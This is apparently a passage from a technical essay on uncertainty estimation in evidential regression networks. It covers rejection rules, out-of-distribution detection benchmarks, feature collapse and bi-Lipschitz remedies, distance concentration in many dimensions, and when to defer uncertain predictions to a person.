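For a GRFN with a likelihood-based precision, σ² estimates A and 1/h estimates E under squared error. One prediction might have σ² = 4 and h = 10, and another σ² = 0.5 and h = 1. A user who cares about total error should reject the first, because its total is 4.1 compared with 1.5, but one who cares only about avoidable error should reject the second, because its 1/h is 1 compared with 0.1. The order switches at w = 0.8. Refusing the predictions with the lowest h is therefore the wrong rule for a user who wants small errors.

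For out-of-distribution detection, the best score is the density of the unfamiliar inputs divided by the density of the ordinary ones, a ratio that doesn't involve the outcome. Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression problem that has a noisy region, a region with few data and a region where the true curve oscillates too fast for the model. The best score for total error rejects the noisy region, the one for detection rejects the region with few data, and the one for regret rejects the places where the model is wrong.

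### What the tests have found

*probly*, a software package with a benchmark from November 2026, ran both tests on ImageNet. In the rejection test, an ordinary single network was highly competitive, although some methods built on several networks beat it. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network at detecting very unfamiliar images. The evidential classifiers EDL and PostNet did worse than the single network at rejection and were among the worst methods at detection. Neither combines prototypes by Dempster's rule, so this isn't a direct test of Denœux's design. But PostNet is loosely similar to that design because it estimates the amount of evidence from the density of learned features.

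Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles have also outperformed approximate Bayesian methods at out-of-distribution detection, which makes ensembles the natural baseline for ENNreg to beat.

Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods, including dropout, ensembles and a Bayesian approximation, on data in which many people had labelled each image. The spread of the labels gives an estimate of A, which let them measure the regret. On CIFAR-10 images, the methods' ranking at finding regret barely correlated with their ranking at out-of-distribution detection (0.18 for similar images and 0.04 for very different ones). It correlated strongly with their ranking in the rejection test (0.96), largely because total error and regret were high for the same images.

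In a regression test, the networks also estimated people's ages from photographs. The unfamiliar inputs were faces of dolls, animals and drawn figures, and photographs of objects and places. The correlations between finding regret and detecting unfamiliar inputs were higher in this test, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well is thus somewhat more likely to identify the people whose ages the network will estimate badly, but this isn't guaranteed.

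Separate estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty helped little. On the two datasets where total error and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than the better of the two estimates alone. This is a problem for any method promoted mainly for separating the two uncertainties, although the experiments did not include GRFN models.

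Direct evidence for GRFN models on changed data is scarce. Denœux writes in the July 2026 lecture that distance to the prototypes gives a "natural warning" where data are missing, but the lecture's benchmark tables include no rejection or out-of-distribution test. His simulation with a gap in the inputs had only one input variable. The closest work on patients is probably *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* (2026), which uses GRFNs to predict survival when some kinds of data are missing. That is a different problem from detecting an unfamiliar scan, because it is already known which data are missing.

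### Feature collapse

Distances between raw images measure similarity poorly, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change almost every value. Engineers therefore place prototypes after the deep network layers that turn an image into features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that these layers may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem called *feature collapse*.

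Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ was close to zero in every training case. The network can predict well from x₁ alone, so it may learn a single feature equal to x₁. A new case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10 then has a feature value of 0, so its distance from a prototype at 0 is zero. If the prototype has a precision of 10 and γ² = 0.25, the network outputs h = 10. If the distance were measured on the original inputs, it would be 10 and h would be about 10⁻¹⁰.

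In a hospital, x₂ could be a blood value that was normal in all past patients, and a new patient with a dangerous value would look routine to the model. Ignoring some inputs is still useful, because otherwise an unusual but medically meaningless value would lower h. The training data can't show whether an input that never varied matters.

Accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show whether a network is uncertain away from its training data. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks on the same two-class problem. They performed equally well, but the one with collapsed features was uncertain only along the border between the classes, while the other was also uncertain away from the data.

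### Keeping distances intact

The usual remedy requires the features f to satisfy a *bi-Lipschitz* condition:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a greater than 0.

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from having huge effects. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes two ways to encourage this. A *gradient penalty* penalises features that change too quickly or too slowly as the input changes, which adds computation to training. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer's weights to limit how far the layer can stretch distances. It needs less memory and computation than a gradient penalty, according to *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021).

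SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines spectral normalisation with an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) measures how dense the training data are around an input's features. Both need less computation than an ensemble because they use only one network and one pass per prediction. *Density-Regression* (2024) applies the idea to regression when the data change.

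Spectral normalisation limits stretching but does not prevent collapse by itself. Combining it with *residual* layers, which compute x + g(x), rules out exact collapse but still allows near-collapse. If g multiplies distances by at most c, and c is below 1, each layer multiplies them by between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the total factor lies between 0.001 and 58, so a case 10 units from a prototype could end up 0.01 units away, with a similarity of almost 1.

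Practical networks often lack even this guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that engineers usually allow c to exceed 1 because this gives better results. It also finds that reducing an image's resolution inside the network causes collapse by itself, because fine detail is lost. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) notes that SNGP does not constrain the batch normalisation layers, which can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. The paper extends the constraint to these layers.

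Compressing images into features can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. A standard ResNet50 turns about 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 features, and no continuous function can do this for every possible image without giving some different images the same features. The network may still preserve distances between realistic images, but this may not help with an unfamiliar input, which need not be realistic.

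*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes another family of methods, which train the features to retain more information about the input, though they may also retain details that don't matter for the prediction. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) suggests withholding part of the data from training, such as all patients with one disease, and checking whether the trained network maps them onto familiar cases. This simple check works with any remedy, but it requires another training run for each withheld group and can't cover cases that nobody anticipated.

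### Distances in many dimensions

Even intact distances become less informative as the number of inputs grows. If two points have d independent inputs with variance 1, their squared distance averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation equals the average for d = 2, but is 14% of it for d = 100 and 1.4% for d = 10,000. With thousands of inputs, almost all pairs of points are about equally far apart.

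One extreme value then hardly affects the distance. The table shows a prototype at the centre of the data, with ENNreg's starting value of γ². The unusual case has one input 6 standard deviations from the centre and is otherwise typical.

| Number of inputs | Similarity of a typical case | Similarity of the unusual case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.00000002 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
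| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 inputs, the extreme value adds about 35 to a squared distance that already varies by about 45 between ordinary cases. A larger γ doesn't solve this, because with γ² = 0.25 a typical case would have a similarity of e⁻²⁵⁰, and the network would treat ordinary cases as unknown too. Real inputs are usually correlated, which makes the problem smaller than it appears in the table.

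*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that limiting how far a network can stretch distances makes matters worse, because the features then crowd around their average. But ENNreg would be unaffected if all features shrank equally and γ grew in proportion. The problem arises when some differences shrink much more than others.

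### More data, better measurement or a human decision

A refusal is most useful if it leads to the right next step.

| Signal | Next step |
|---|---|
| High σ², high h | Measure more accurately or add an informative input |
| Low h based on the likelihood | Collect more data on similar cases |
| Low h based on distance | Check the record for errors, then ask a person |
| Strong conflict between sources | Inspect the sources |
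| Bounds that favour different actions | Ask a person or delay the decision |

More records of the same kind can reduce 1/h but not σ². A new blood test might reduce σ² if it explains why similar patients recover at different speeds.

A low h also doesn't prove that a label for that case is worth obtaining. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label next. On seven image datasets, the results were generally close to or worse than those from random choice, although on the age data they were 3% to 8% better. Labeling a rare input may correct a large error there but improve few other predictions. In the *probly* benchmark, choosing what to label by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty.

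Changes over time can help distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. *probly* demonstrates this on a stream of data whose inputs change abruptly. The epistemic estimate rose briefly, then fell as the model learned about the new region, while the aleatory estimate stayed high because the labels there were noisy. If a warning persists after many new cases, collecting more probably won't help.

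Having a person decide also has a cost, and is worth it only if the person can find out something the network doesn't know. Suppose an engineer can do an inspection, at a cost of 0.2, that shows whether the load will exceed the limit, and stops the machine only if it will. At h = 0.1, the expected cost of this is at most 0.2 + 0.63 = 0.83, which is less than the cost of stopping the machine at once. At h = 10, it is at most 0.21, so a cautious user would still choose the inspection, because running the machine without it could have an expected cost of 0.55. With the plain normal distribution, running the machine has an expected cost of 0.135, so the user would skip the inspection.
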